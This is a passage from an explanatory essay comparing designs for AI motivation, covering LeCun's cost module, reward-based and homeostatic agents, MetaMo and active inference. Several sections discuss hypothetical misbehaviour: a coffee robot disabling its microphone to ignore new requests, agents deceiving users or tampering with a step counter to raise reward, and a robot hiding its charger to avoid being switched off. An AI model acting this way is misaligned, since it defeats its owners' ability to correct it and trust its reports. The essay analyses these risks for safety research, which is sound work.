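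The Mars robots example shows why giving an AI a goal is harder than it sounds. Suppose the robots need a machine that makes oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that they don't have. They have to think of substitutes and prefer the promising ones, even though their programmers never mentioned lubricants. Byrnes expects learned values to guide them, spreading back from the colony to the steps that lead to it, as the fox's values spread back from the berries. But someone still has to define a successful colony for the simple, hardwired part that starts this process.

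Byrnes also disputes the claim that a machine would ignore later requests only if someone designed it to. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. Its owner comes to ask for tea instead. The robot predicts that if it hears the request, it will fetch tea and the coffee will never arrive. Switching off its microphone therefore serves its goal better, even though nobody programmed it to ignore requests. The problem arises because the robot's goal is to fetch coffee, not to do what its owner currently wants. A designer who could reliably install the second goal would avoid the problem, but Hawkins doesn't explain how to install either one.

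Byrnes also finds a contradiction in the book. In one chapter, Hawkins writes that the neocortex's model "by itself has no goals or values". In a later chapter, he describes "we", meaning the model of ourselves in the neocortex, as trapped in a body that the old brain largely controls, and he hopes that intelligence will let us imagine a better future and work towards it. But a model with no values could not hope for anything. Byrnes thinks Hawkins has assigned the motives he is proud of, such as curiosity about the universe, to the cortex and the ones he would rather not have to the brainstem, when in fact they all begin in the same place.

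Hawkins repeated this view at the end of his conversation with Clay on The Jim Rutt Show, after the project had begun. He said that the neocortex has no desires and that the technology itself is no more dangerous than a map. He added that people will have to embed it in something else and assign it tasks and goals, and that they must be careful when they do. Clay did not discuss the point, and neither of them mentioned Byrnes.

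This is the closest thing to an answer, and it concedes most of what Byrnes asked for. Hawkins accepts that a finished machine will have goals and that the danger comes from them, but he leaves the choice of goals to whoever uses the technology. That works for a map because a person reads it and then decides what to do. But his Mars robots would have to repair broken tools and invent new ones without instructions from Earth, so they would have to decide what to do themselves.

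### LeCun's cost module

LeCun does include a place for motives. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he describes an agent with six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the senses.
- The world model fills in what perception has missed and predicts what would follow from different actions.
- Short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states, along with their costs.
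- The actor proposes actions.
- The cost module measures how uncomfortable a state is for the agent.
- The configurator adjusts all the others to suit the task.

To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states they would lead to, and the cost module scores each state. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total cost, and the agent carries out the first step or two before planning again. LeCun adds a faster mode for familiar tasks, in which the actor responds directly to what the agent perceives. The agent can train this mode on the results of its slower planning, so that with practice it can do a task without planning each step.

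The cost of a state s is

C(s) = Σ uᵢICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼTCⱼ(s)

The first sum is the intrinsic cost. Each ICᵢ measures immediate discomfort in a way that the designers write and the agent can never change. The second sum is the trainable critic. Each TCⱼ is a learned estimate, and training retrieves an old state from short-term memory and moves the estimate for that state closer to the intrinsic cost that followed it. The critic does the same job as the fox's value function, with the sign reversed. LeCun also intends it to represent subgoals. The configurator controls the weights uᵢ and vⱼ, which set how much each term counts.

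Suppose a household robot with a low battery has to take a tray of drinks to a guest. It could deliver the tray now or recharge first. The table gives one figure per plan for each term to keep the arithmetic short. The full method would add up the costs of every predicted state.

| Term | Deliver now | Recharge first | Weight, normal | Weight, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force on the body (intrinsic) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
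| Energy shortage now (intrinsic) | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Energy shortage later (critic) | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tray not delivered (critic) | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total cost, normal weights** | **7** | **9** | | |
| **Total cost, cautious weights** | **13** | **10** | | |

With the normal weights, delivering the tray has a total cost of 1 + 2 + 4 + 0 = 7 and recharging has a total cost of 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 8 = 9, so the robot sets off with the drinks. If the configurator doubles the two energy weights, the totals become 13 and 10, and the robot goes to its charger. The robot's predictions and built-in costs are the same in both cases.

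LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be immutable, because an agent that could edit it might drift into bad behaviour. But a cost term has almost no influence if its weight is close to zero, so the safeguard works only if the configurator sets the weights well. He suggests keeping the configurator's control simple, perhaps limiting it to the balance between a few basic drives, so that people can predict and direct the agent.

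LeCun's design has a lot in common with Byrnes's. Both combine a large learned model with a small fixed source of motives and a critic that learns to predict that source's output. The two disagree about anatomy, since LeCun compares his intrinsic cost, the fixed part, to the amygdala, which Byrnes counts among the parts that learn. They disagree much more about how hard the fixed part will be to write.

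### Pain in a robot and pain in a person

LeCun suggests an intrinsic cost that rises when a robot experiences excessive force, is exposed to dangerous heat or chemicals, or has a nearly empty battery. A robot with legs might also have a built-in drive to stand up and walk. He also suggests curiosity and social drives, which would make the agent seek human company, enjoy praise and find people's pain unpleasant.

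An engineer could quickly write the simpler drives, such as one based on a force sensor, because the sensor already produces a number. No sensor measures another person's pain, so a fixed rule would have to infer it from the agent's learned world model. The designers can't know in advance how that model will represent a person who is hurt and hiding it. LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" gives the social drives about a sentence. More than half of the paper is about the world model, which he calls the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. He also leaves open how the configurator could learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

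Byrnes made this criticism at length in a 2023 essay, arguing that LeCun's paper "has an unsolved technical alignment problem". Alignment here means getting an AI to want what its designers intended. He objects that the paper gives no method for writing an intrinsic cost that would make a very capable agent care about people, and that the obvious attempts, such as a reward for praise, could produce an agent that manipulates people to get praise.

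LeCun has given two general answers to this kind of worry. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". Hawkins makes the same point, and it has the same weakness here, because LeCun's agent does have drives. LeCun also wrote on Twitter in 2023 that nobody can simply "solve" alignment, just as nobody solved the safety of cars or turbojets once and for all, and that engineers make machines reliable by refining them continually. In talks he describes the refinements as guardrails, extra cost terms that an agent has to respect whatever its task. For example, a kitchen robot holding a knife might have a guardrail against swinging its arms when people are near.

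The comparison with turbojets is fair for robots of that kind, because engineers could watch the robot, find the situations the rule had missed and add another term. The comparison is less reassuring for an agent that can plan around the people testing it, which is the case Byrnes has in mind. LeCun's answer also describes only how people might improve a first attempt at the social drives, and he has not published such an attempt.

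### What his later systems minimise

The systems that LeCun and his colleagues have built since 2022 have much simpler motives than those the paper describes. In June 2025, his group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then trained a version on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms to predict the effects of an arm's movements.

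To give this system a task, a person shows it a picture of the finished result, which the model converts into its own internal representation. For each possible sequence of movements, the model predicts the representation of the camera image that would follow and measures its distance from the representation of the goal. The arm makes the first movement of the sequence with the smallest distance, then the system takes a new camera image and replans. In laboratories new to it, the system picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. For these longer tasks, the researchers also supplied pictures of intermediate stages, such as the gripper closed around a cup.

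The cost in V-JEPA 2 is the mismatch with a goal image, and it changes with every task. The system has neither an intrinsic cost nor a trainable critic, and the researchers do the configurator's work by choosing the images. *LeWorldModel* (2026), a smaller system that LeCun developed with colleagues, also has no built-in drives and plans by reducing the distance to a goal image.

Setting a goal with a photograph is a sensible way to test a world model, and it keeps people in charge of the goals. It works for a task such as placing a cup on a table, where a photograph can define success. A photograph of a contented family would give a household robot little guidance on how to treat them, and an agent could match the picture by mistreating them. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to continue developing world models. At its launch, the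 company described systems that would plan their actions subject to safety guardrails, but it did not specify the guardrails.

### Would any reward do?

Silver and Sutton come from RL, where the reward has always been the starting point. In 2021 they published *Reward is enough* with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. *Reward is enough* proposes the hypothesis that intelligence and its associated abilities can all be understood as helping an agent maximise reward in its environment. Researchers usually treat perception, memory, language and social skill as separate problems, each with its own objective. Silver and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently good learner would acquire all of them by pursuing a single reward, if its environment was rich enough to require them.

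One of their examples is a squirrel that is rewarded for avoiding hunger. To do well, it has to recognise nuts, crack them, remember where it buried them and plan for the winter. It may also have to mislead other squirrels about where its store is.

"Reward Is Enough" goes further and argues that the choice of reward may not matter much for intelligence, because the world is complicated enough that even a trivial reward could require great ability. An agent that received +1 for every round pebble it collected would have to learn to tell pebbles apart and find its way to beaches. Later it might study the tides, persuade people to help, use vehicles, and set up a company to collect pebbles on a large scale.

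The pebble example supports the claim about ability, at least as a thought experiment, but it is alarming as an account of motivation. If almost any reward can produce intelligence, then a machine's intelligence is no evidence that somebody chose its reward well. The pebble company would be highly capable but serve no need, and its founder would have no reason to stop after clearing the beaches. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called the reward function arbitrary. He said it might be winning for a chess program, nuts for a squirrel, or pleasure and the absence of pain for an animal. He added that he would include a term for understanding the environment better.

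Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number poorly summarises what people and animals want, since they often have to balance conflicting aims. They also considered it dangerous to build a powerful agent that maximises one number, and argued for agents that keep their objectives separate. It may be possible to write any such balance as one number, as a defender of the original paper could argue, but somebody would have to know the right balance first.

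### A reward that users adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that AI has nearly exhausted what it can learn from human text, and that future agents will learn mostly from long streams of their own experience. Such agents can't depend on a person to judge every action in advance, because the person may fail to recognise an idea better than their own, so the reward should come from what happens after they act. They call such rewards grounded and list dozens of possible sources, including heart rate, exam results, profit, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. A person's report can also be grounded if it follows the event. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

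No single measurement would suit every purpose, so they propose a second neural network to produce the reward. This network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. If a user asks to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. If the user asks to learn Spanish, it might use exam results.

Learning happens at two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns by trial and error to raise the number the network gives it, and it can make thousands of attempts without human input. At the upper level, the user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback changes the network. A little human feedback could therefore guide a great deal of independent learning. For example, the fitness agent might discover that it can raise the step count by sending its user on walks at midnight. If the user complains,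 the network learns to give more weight to sleep, and the agent has to find a better plan.

Of the designs in which people specify the goals, this design includes the fullest account of how a wrong goal could be corrected. Silver and Sutton apply it to the story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and suggest that the reward network could respond to signs of human concern and change the goal long before the paperclips used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with the way people set targets for each other and revise them when somebody games the system, and they admit that it does not guarantee perfect alignment.

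Byrnes responded within weeks with an essay that makes the same charge against their paper that he had made against LeCun's. He objects that the top-level goal is still a user's expressed satisfaction, which a capable agent could raise by misleading the user as well as by helping. The midnight walks are an easy case because the user notices them. If the agent had found a way to make the step counter overcount, the user would probably have reported being very satisfied.

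Silver and Sutton's remarks on paperclips are the closest they have come to a reply, and they wrote them before the criticism appeared. They assume that people will notice the trouble and that the agent will let them correct it. Their account of the reward network, on which the whole design depends, is only a few paragraphs long and little more than an outline. They do not explain how the network would interpret "fitter" before the first complaint, or how it should weigh a user's pleasure today against their health in ten years.

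### Subgoals that the agent sets itself

LeCun left open how an agent could find its own subgoals. Sutton presented a more definite proposal in 2025, the OaK (Options and Knowledge) architecture. An "option" is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop, such as walking to the door and stopping there.

An OaK agent starts with an ordinary reward and learns a value function for it. While learning, it develops features, internal signals that respond to some aspect of its situation. A kitchen robot might acquire one that is active when a cupboard is open. The agent ranks its features by how useful they seem and, for each of the best ones, sets itself the problem of reaching a situation in which that feature is active. It learns a model of what each solution, called an option, leads to and how much reward it brings along the way, then plans with these larger steps instead of single movements.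 The agent keeps the features that prove useful in planning and replaces the others.

The subproblems need a limit, or the robot might smash a cupboard to open it. In earlier work, Sutton and several colleagues proposed "reward-respecting" subtasks. While the agent works on one, it still counts all the ordinary reward it gains or loses. When it stops, it adds its usual estimate of the value of the situation it has reached, plus a bonus if the feature is active. Breaking the cupboard door would lose more reward than the bonus adds, so the robot learns to use the handle.

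OaK offers a plausible account of how a goal such as opening a cupboard could arise without a programmer specifying it or a built-in drive for it. The process resembles play, in which a child spends an hour learning to make a toy rattle and only later has a use for the skill. But OaK is still a research plan. Sutton says that it depends on training deep networks continually without their losing the ability to learn, and on generating good new features, neither of which anyone can do reliably.

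The main reward still comes from outside the agent, as in most of Sutton's work, and it constrains every subproblem. For example, an OaK agent that received +1 for each round pebble would set itself problems about tides and lorries, but it would still take the pebble reward into account when solving them.

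## The view that motivation is the regulation of many needs

An agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it finds can always gain by finding another. An animal may need water to survive, but drinking too much could kill it. Some researchers think motivation in general is more like thirst than pebble collecting. They would give each of a machine's homeostatic needs a target level, called a set point, or a target range. The further a need was from its target, the stronger the machine's urge to return to it would be.

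This view concerns what the drives contain, so a designer could combine it with Byrnes's steering subsystem or LeCun's cost module. Its supporters think it describes animals well, and many also hope it would make machines safer, since an agent that has enough of everything should have little reason to take more.

### A reward that depends on the gap

The psychologist Clark Hull, whose drive-reduction theory dominated the study of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, thought that outcomes are rewarding because they reduce a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned a version of his idea into a reward function. They describe the body as a list of quantities, such as glucose and temperature, and define the drive D as the body's distance from its set points:

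D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of a quantity and hᵢ* is its set point, while n and m control how steeply the drive rises as gaps widen. The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

r = D(before) − D(after)

In the simplest case there is one need, n is 2 and m is 1, so the drive is the square of the gap. Suppose the set point is 10 and a meal adds 3.

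| Level before | Drive before | Level after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 7 | 9 | 27 |
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 8.5 | 2.25 | 11.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 12 | 4 | −3 |

The same meal gives a reward of 27 to a hungry agent and −3 to one that is nearly full. The agent can learn from these rewards with the ordinary TD rule, so places and actions that lead to food gain value as they did for the fox. Hull had trouble explaining why anyone works for money, which doesn't reduce any bodily need by itself. In this version, money gains value because it predicts things that reduce those needs.

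With squared gaps, each need contributes separately, so thirst doesn't affect how rewarding food is. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 so that a large gap in one need reduces the reward for meeting another. With n = 4 and m = 2, the meal at level 4 still gives a reward of 27 if hunger is the only need. But if the agent's water is also 8 below its set point, the meal lowers the drive only from about 73.4 to 64.6, a reward of 8.8. A drink that adds 3 would give a reward of 29.6, so the agent should drink first. The formula thus gives a reason for Keramati and Gutkin's observation that nobody plays chess on an empty stomach.

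They also prove that if the agent discounts later rewards, the behaviour that earns the most reward also minimises the total discounted deviation from the set points. Without discounting, the rewards and punishments cancel, and only the first and last levels count. An agent that starved for a month and then ate its fill would score the same as one that had stayed well fed.

### Acting before the need arises

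Animals often act before they lack anything, which Hull's theory did not explain. In one experiment, experimenters gave animals the same cue each day and then injected them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had already begun to compensate. Keramati and Gutkin gave simulated agents the same problem, with a choice between warming themselves at the cue and doing nothing. Doing nothing led to a larger deviation from normal temperature and so a larger punishment, and the agents learned to warm themselves in advance.

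A further simulation tested whether an agent has to visit dangerous states to learn that they are bad. One agent started 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge. It took a million steps of one unit each and never went more than 40 units away. Among 100,000 such agents, each taking 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61 units. Each step in the wrong direction immediately brings a small punishment, so most agents turned back early. This depends on danger increasing smoothly, which it doesn't for a robot at the top of a staircase, for example.

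The body takes time to digest food, but the reward arrives with the first bite. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain calculates reward from an estimate of the food's effect on the body, based on taste and smell. Consistent with this, thirsty animals learned to press a key that put water in their mouths but not one that put the same amount directly into their stomachs. The estimate can also be wrong. To model very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T that doesn't depend on need. With a bonus of 5, the meal at level 9 in the table would earn 2 instead of −3. In their simulation, hungry agents with ordinary food settled at the set point, while agents with the tasty food settled above it and ate more in total.

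Most of these simulations reproduce known psychological findings, and the theory has adjustable parameters, so they are weaker evidence than a successful new prediction. The paper does make some new predictions. For example, if one outcome will bring an animal closer to its set point and another will push it away, the animal should take the helpful one first. Keramati and Gutkin also connect their theory to hunger-sensitive neurons that influence dopamine, and treat drive as equivalent to the "surprise" that agents minimise in active inference.

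### From Psi to MetaMo

A separate line of work has used needs to design whole artificial minds. It began with the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, whose Psi theory includes needs for company, certainty and competence as well as bodily needs such as energy and water. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach developed the theory into a software architecture, MicroPsi, and described it in his 2009 book *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*.

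Both designs include modulators, settings that control how an agent thinks without changing what it is trying to do. MicroPsi's modulators include arousal, the level of detail in perception and planning, and a selection threshold that makes it harder for a new motive to displace the current one. Two hikers may want to reach the same hut, but the one with an hour of daylight left will ignore the view and plan more roughly than the one with a whole afternoon.

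Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, adapted the theory with colleagues in a system called OpenPsi, which they described in 2012. He and Ruiting Lian later added MetaMo, a mathematical framework for motivation as a whole. It treats an agent's motivational state as a combination of its goals and modulators. At each step, the agent appraises the situation and then decides what to do. Together, these two operations form a function, F, that produces the next motivational state.

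### Needs for a conversation

Chatbots have no body to regulate, so Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, proposed replacing bodily needs with ones that suit dialogue: competence, uncertainty reduction, affiliation, affinity, legitimacy, nurturing and aesthetic coherence. Legitimacy covers ethical and safety limits, and affinity is the quality of the rapport with a particular user. They want the agent to keep each need within a target band, not to maximise nurturing forever "like some pathological caretaker".

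Six modulators then set the agent's style of thought. Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant tone of its thinking, arousal is its speed and readiness to act, and dominance is its tendency to approach rather than avoid. Resolution level trades detail against speed, focus keeps the current goal stable, and exteroception balances attention to the user against reflection. The agent calculates all six from its needs and urges before it interprets the user's latest message, so it could read the same remark differently at different times.

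The full cycle has ten stages. Mikeda and Goertzel illustrate it with a scenario in which a student arrives in distress and meets a companion agent that guides people through meditation.

| Stage | What happens with the distressed student |
|---|---|
| 1. Perception | The agent detects signs of distress and recalls recent sessions |
| 2. Need estimation | Nurturing, affinity and competence become pressing |
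| 3. Cognitive modulation | Arousal, detail and attention to the student rise |
| 4. Feeling state | The combination gets the label "concern" |
| 5. Appraisal | The agent classifies the situation as distress and an emotional opening |
| 6. Candidate generation | It lists possible acts, such as empathising, guiding the breath or staying silent |
| 7. Scoring and selection | A quick method favours empathy; a slower one favours empathy and then a breathing exercise, which wins |
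| 8. Action execution | The agent carries out the chosen act |
| 9. Outcome evaluation and learning | The student responds well, so the agent becomes more likely to do this again |
| 10. Governor blending | The agent moves part of the way to its new motivational state |

In this design, a feeling describes the agent's state before it acts, and an emotion classifies the result afterwards. The agent chooses an abstract act before it writes any text, so a developer could look up which need led to a reply. The second example, a research assistant, uses the same mechanism but gives more weight to uncertainty and competence. If asked for a broad summary of work on sleep and memory, it would first ask the user to narrow the question.

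Some of the formulas don't yet do what the text promises. The urge for each need is

uᵢ = ωᵢ · φᵢ(tᵢ − nᵢ)

where ωᵢ is the need's importance, tᵢ its target and φᵢ a curve that rises with the gap. Mikeda and Goertzel define nᵢ as a deficit, but the formula makes sense only if it is a current level. With the S-shaped curve they suggest, a level above the target merely weakens the urge. An agent that had given too much care would have less reason to give more, but nothing in this formula would make it give less. Keramati and Gutkin's drive avoids the problem because it rises on both sides of the set point.

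The scoring rule has a similar weakness. For each goal, the agent takes the geometric mean of the considerations in an act's favour, so that a high score can't hide a low one. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, have an arithmetic mean of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. The agent then lowers each goal's result for any objections and adds up the results. A strong objection under the legitimacy goal therefore removes only that goal's contribution, and the act could still be chosen for its scores on the others. Mikeda and Goertzel say that a strong objection, such as one about safety, works like a veto, but a true veto would have to multiply the whole sum.

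### The overgoals and the contraction condition

MetaMo places two "overgoals" above the rest. Individuation favours a stable identity, caution and safety limits, while transcendence favours exploration and growth. Goertzel and Mikeda expect an agent with only individuation to become rigid and one with only transcendence to become reckless. The balance between the two sets what fraction of the way the agent moves towards its new state at the end of each cycle.

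The framework also requires that small differences in motivation do not grow into large ones:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c·d(x, y) + ε, with c < 1

Here x and y are two possible motivational states, d is the distance between them and F is one full update. Suppose c is 0.8, ε is 0.1 and the two states start 10 apart. After one update they are at most 8.1 apart, and after two at most 6.58. This upper bound eventually falls to about 0.5, which is ε/(1 − c). So if a rude message leaves the agent slightly more guarded than it would have been, the effect should fade, provided later messages are the same with or without the rude one.

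This property would be useful in a machine that runs for years, but it does not ensure that the motives are good. An agent could settle just as reliably into flattering its users. Moving only part of the way to a new state does not guarantee the property. If a full update doubled the distance between two states, a fifth of that update could still increase it by 20%. Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they have not finished connecting their scoring rule to the condition.

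They call the paper an "architectural synthesis with partial formalization" and report no experiments, so nobody knows whether the companion agent would treat a distressed student better than an ordinary chatbot with good instructions. They also concede that a system might learn to imitate compliance while pursuing something else, and they hope that visible records of its needs and decisions would expose this.

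### Machines with batteries and partners

Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi, whose work appears in the review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trained a robot on homeostatic reward. They aimed to produce integrated behaviour from the single objective of keeping the robot's body stable, instead of rewarding each skill separately.

A need can also adjust a more conventional reward. Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, simulated vehicles searching for a hidden target. As battery level and mission time move outside their best range, a "motivational gate" adds a growing penalty that discourages wasteful movement. The vehicles learned faster and navigated more safely than standard RL agents. But the design also learns from radio cues and plans ahead, so the gate may account for little of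 the improvement.

An agent's needs can include the state of another agent's body. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a simulated agent whose energy drops below −0.7 cannot move until its partner feeds it, and the episode ends if either agent's energy falls below −1. Rare accidents also drain an agent's energy, so even one that eats well may need its partner to feed it.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) reports that agents in experiments of this kind that could observe a partner's state, such as its hunger, did not help unless their own drive included the partner's deviation from its set point. Homeostasis by itself therefore produced no concern for others, and the researchers had to add that concern to the reward.

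### Language models with two needs

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, has designed tests of whether AI agents can keep several needs in balance. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes small grid worlds in which an agent loses points for too little or too much food or drink, and surplus food cannot make up for thirst. Harder versions add gold and silver, which the agent can collect without limit but must still balance.

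In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two language models similar problems in text, without the map. At each step the model chose how much to consume, then received the new levels and a reward that fell if it had consumed too much or too little. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each did ten runs of 100 steps on every problem. Both mostly succeeded with one need, but with two independent needs they often began well and then consumed far too much for one of them.

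In one run, GPT-4o mini was 301 units over the target for its second need when it began raising its consumption by 5 units at a time, from 15 to 20 to 25 and so on, with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units and was 10,984 over the target. Its first need stayed within a few units of the target. In a different problem, with two goods that each brought diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided its ten available units between the goods, but by step 11 it was putting all ten into the first, and it was still doing so at step 100. A hint about balance helped, but some runs still failed.

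Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to the runaway maximisers of AI safety thought experiments. They suggest that models fall back on maximisation when confused, but also that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions. The second explanation fits the steady increases of 5 at least as well, because a language model learns to continue sequences. An agent trying to maximise consumption would have no reason to increase it so slowly.

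*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* shows that the failures happen but not how common they are, because it presents selected runs and gives no failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta argue that averages would hide when each failure began and which need it affected. That is a good reason to publish individual runs, but not to omit failure rates. Both models are also small and date from 2024. More importantly, neither was trained on a homeostatic reward. They were only given a description of one, so the tests provide little evidence about agents whose drives are homeostatic.

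### Are bounded needs safer?

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) treats misalignment as a special case of balancing conflicting objectives, a problem that every animal faces. Over some 500 million years, evolution equipped animals to balance feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating, but AI systems have undergone no comparable selection for this ability. Pihlakas argues that bounded objectives also weaken the incentive for extreme action, because an agent close to its targets has little to gain from it.

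The argument is sound for an agent that has only bounded needs, but most useful machines will also have work to do. Suppose an agent pays a squared penalty for hunger and earns 4 points of gold for each unit of hunger it accepts. It does best at 2 units of hunger, where the reward from slightly more gold equals the penalty for the extra hunger. If it becomes ten times better at earning gold, the best level of hunger rises to 20 units. An unbounded goal can therefore overwhelm a bounded one as the agent gets more capable, just as the bonus for tasty food pushed Keramati and Gutkin's agents past their set point.

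Pihlakas anticipates this problem. He wants unbounded goals to bring diminishing returns, and the weight of safety goals to increase rapidly as the agent departs from them. He also cites a proposal by Vamplew and colleagues that an agent should pursue performance only after bringing its safety objectives up to a threshold.

A single reward can also have diminishing returns for each need. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between finding food, at 3 units an hour, and making friends, at 2. If its reward is the plain sum of the two, it will spend all ten hours on food. If its reward is log(food) + log(friendship), it will spend five hours on each, because each extra unit of food or friendship adds less than the one before. The reward is a single number in both cases. Keramati and Gutkin's agents also learn from one number, and Mikeda and Goertzel's design gives each act a single score.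 An agent with one body eventually has to choose between actions, so it needs some way to compare its needs.

There are still practical reasons to keep the needs separate for as long as possible. An engineer who sees only a total of −50 cannot tell whether a robot is overheating or running out of power. Agents may also learn to meet their needs more easily when the needs are separate. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), agents move around a grid with several overlapping resources and see only the nine squares around them. If an agent stays where one resource is plentiful, its other needs get worse. The agents did better with a modular design, in which a separate learner handles each need and the learners compete over the next action. This benefit concerns how well an agent learns, so it would apply equally to an agent with harmful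 needs.

A more serious doubt about safety is that an agent has to keep its needs met in future as well as now. Keramati and Gutkin proved that a homeostatic agent tries to minimise its deviations over all the time it cares about. Suppose a robot with a full battery predicts a 1 in 100 chance that somebody will remove its charger, which would make it lose 100 units of reward. Preventing this is worth 1 unit to the robot, so it might hide the charger if that took 0.5 units of effort, but it would not build a fortress around it if that took 5. The more capable the robot became, the less effort such precautions would take. It could even write a second program, with no needs of its own, solely to guard the charger.

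A supporter could reply that a well-designed robot would have other needs, such as staying within the limits its owner set, and that hiding the charger would violate them. This may be right, but safety would then come from the need to respect those limits, which somebody would have to define. The bound still helps, because the robot can never gain more than 1 unit by protecting its charger, so a modest penalty for deceiving its owner would be enough to stop it. A pebble collector that expected to gather another billion pebbles if nobody switched it off would need a far larger penalty.

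## The view that preferences are predictions and no reward is needed

A homeostatic agent still learns from a reward, which it gets by bringing its body closer to a target. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues think a theory of motivation doesn't need a reward. In their theory, active inference, an animal has a model of the world in which it is usually fed, warm and safe, and it acts to make its observations match that model. A hungry animal looks for food because its model predicts that it will be fed.

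### How perception and action share one aim

Friston measures the misfit between a model and an observation as surprise, which is −log P(o), where P(o) is the probability the model assigns to observation o. This is a technical sense of the word. A body temperature of 30 °C is very surprising whether or not the person feels surprised, because human bodies are hardly ever that cold. To calculate surprise exactly, an agent would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. Variational free energy is easier to work with:

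F = D[Q(s), P(s|o)] − log P(o)

Here s stands for the hidden causes of the observation, Q(s) for the agent's current beliefs about them, and P(s|o) for the beliefs that perfect reasoning would produce. D measures how far apart Q(s) and P(s|o) are. It is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise.

Suppose a woman wakes up shivering. She thinks at first that she has a fever, then notices that the window has blown open. Perception has brought her beliefs closer to the truth, so D falls. But she is still cold, which her model still gives a low probability, so she acts to make the world match her expectation of being warm, by shutting the window.

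Natural selection can supply some of these expectations. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples, and adds that experience can shape others. In these terms, a set point is an expectation that the agent holds very firmly.

The word "expect" has two meanings here. A man lost in a desert correctly predicts that he will be thirsty tomorrow, but according to the theory he also expects to have enough water. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid, Friston and colleagues, 2020) represents the two meanings separately, using Q for what the agent predicts and C for a target distribution that encodes its preferences. Evidence about the desert changes Q but not C, so the expectation in C is very much like what most people would call a desire.

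### A fox that looks before it eats

To choose a plan, the agent has to score observations it has not yet made. It uses expected free energy, G, and picks the plan for which G is lowest:

G = expected mismatch − expected information gain

The mismatch of an observation is −log C(o), which is small for observations the agent strongly prefers. Information gain is how much an observation would change the agent's beliefs about the hidden state of the world. Da Costa and colleagues group the terms slightly differently, as risk (the gap between predicted and preferred states) plus ambiguity (how unclear the observations would be).

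Suppose a fox finds two new berry bushes and knows that one is good and one is poor, but not which. The good bush has ripe berries on three visits out of four, and the poor one on one out of four. The fox can try a bush, or it can climb a rock and see where the birds are feeding, which is always at the good bush. Its preferences C assign a probability of 1/2 to finding berries, 1/4 to finding an empty bush and 1/4 to the view from the rock. With logarithms to base 2, the mismatch is 1 bit for berries and 2 bits for either of the other outcomes.

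| Situation | Action | Expected mismatch | Expected information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox doesn't know which bush is good | Try either bush | 1.5 | 0.19 | 1.31 |
| | Climb the rock | 2 | 1 | **1** |
| Fox has seen birds on the left | Go to the left bush | 1.25 | 0 | **1.25** |
| | Go to the right bush | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| | Climb the rock again | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the fox tries a bush at random, it has an even chance of finding berries but learns little about which bush is good. From the rock, it can see which bush is good, which gives it exactly 1 bit of information because the two were equally likely. So the fox climbs the rock first and then goes to the left bush to eat. If it had counted only mismatch, it would have tried a bush straight away. Once it has looked, it has nothing left to learn from the rock, so the value of G for climbing doubles even though the fox's preferences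 haven't changed.

This is how active inference produces curiosity without a separate curiosity drive, which Byrnes lists among the drives that designers may have to build in. Curiosity is part of the formula that scores every plan, and it fades as the agent learns. The formula also measures information and preferences in the same unit, so in principle nobody has to decide how to weigh one against the other.

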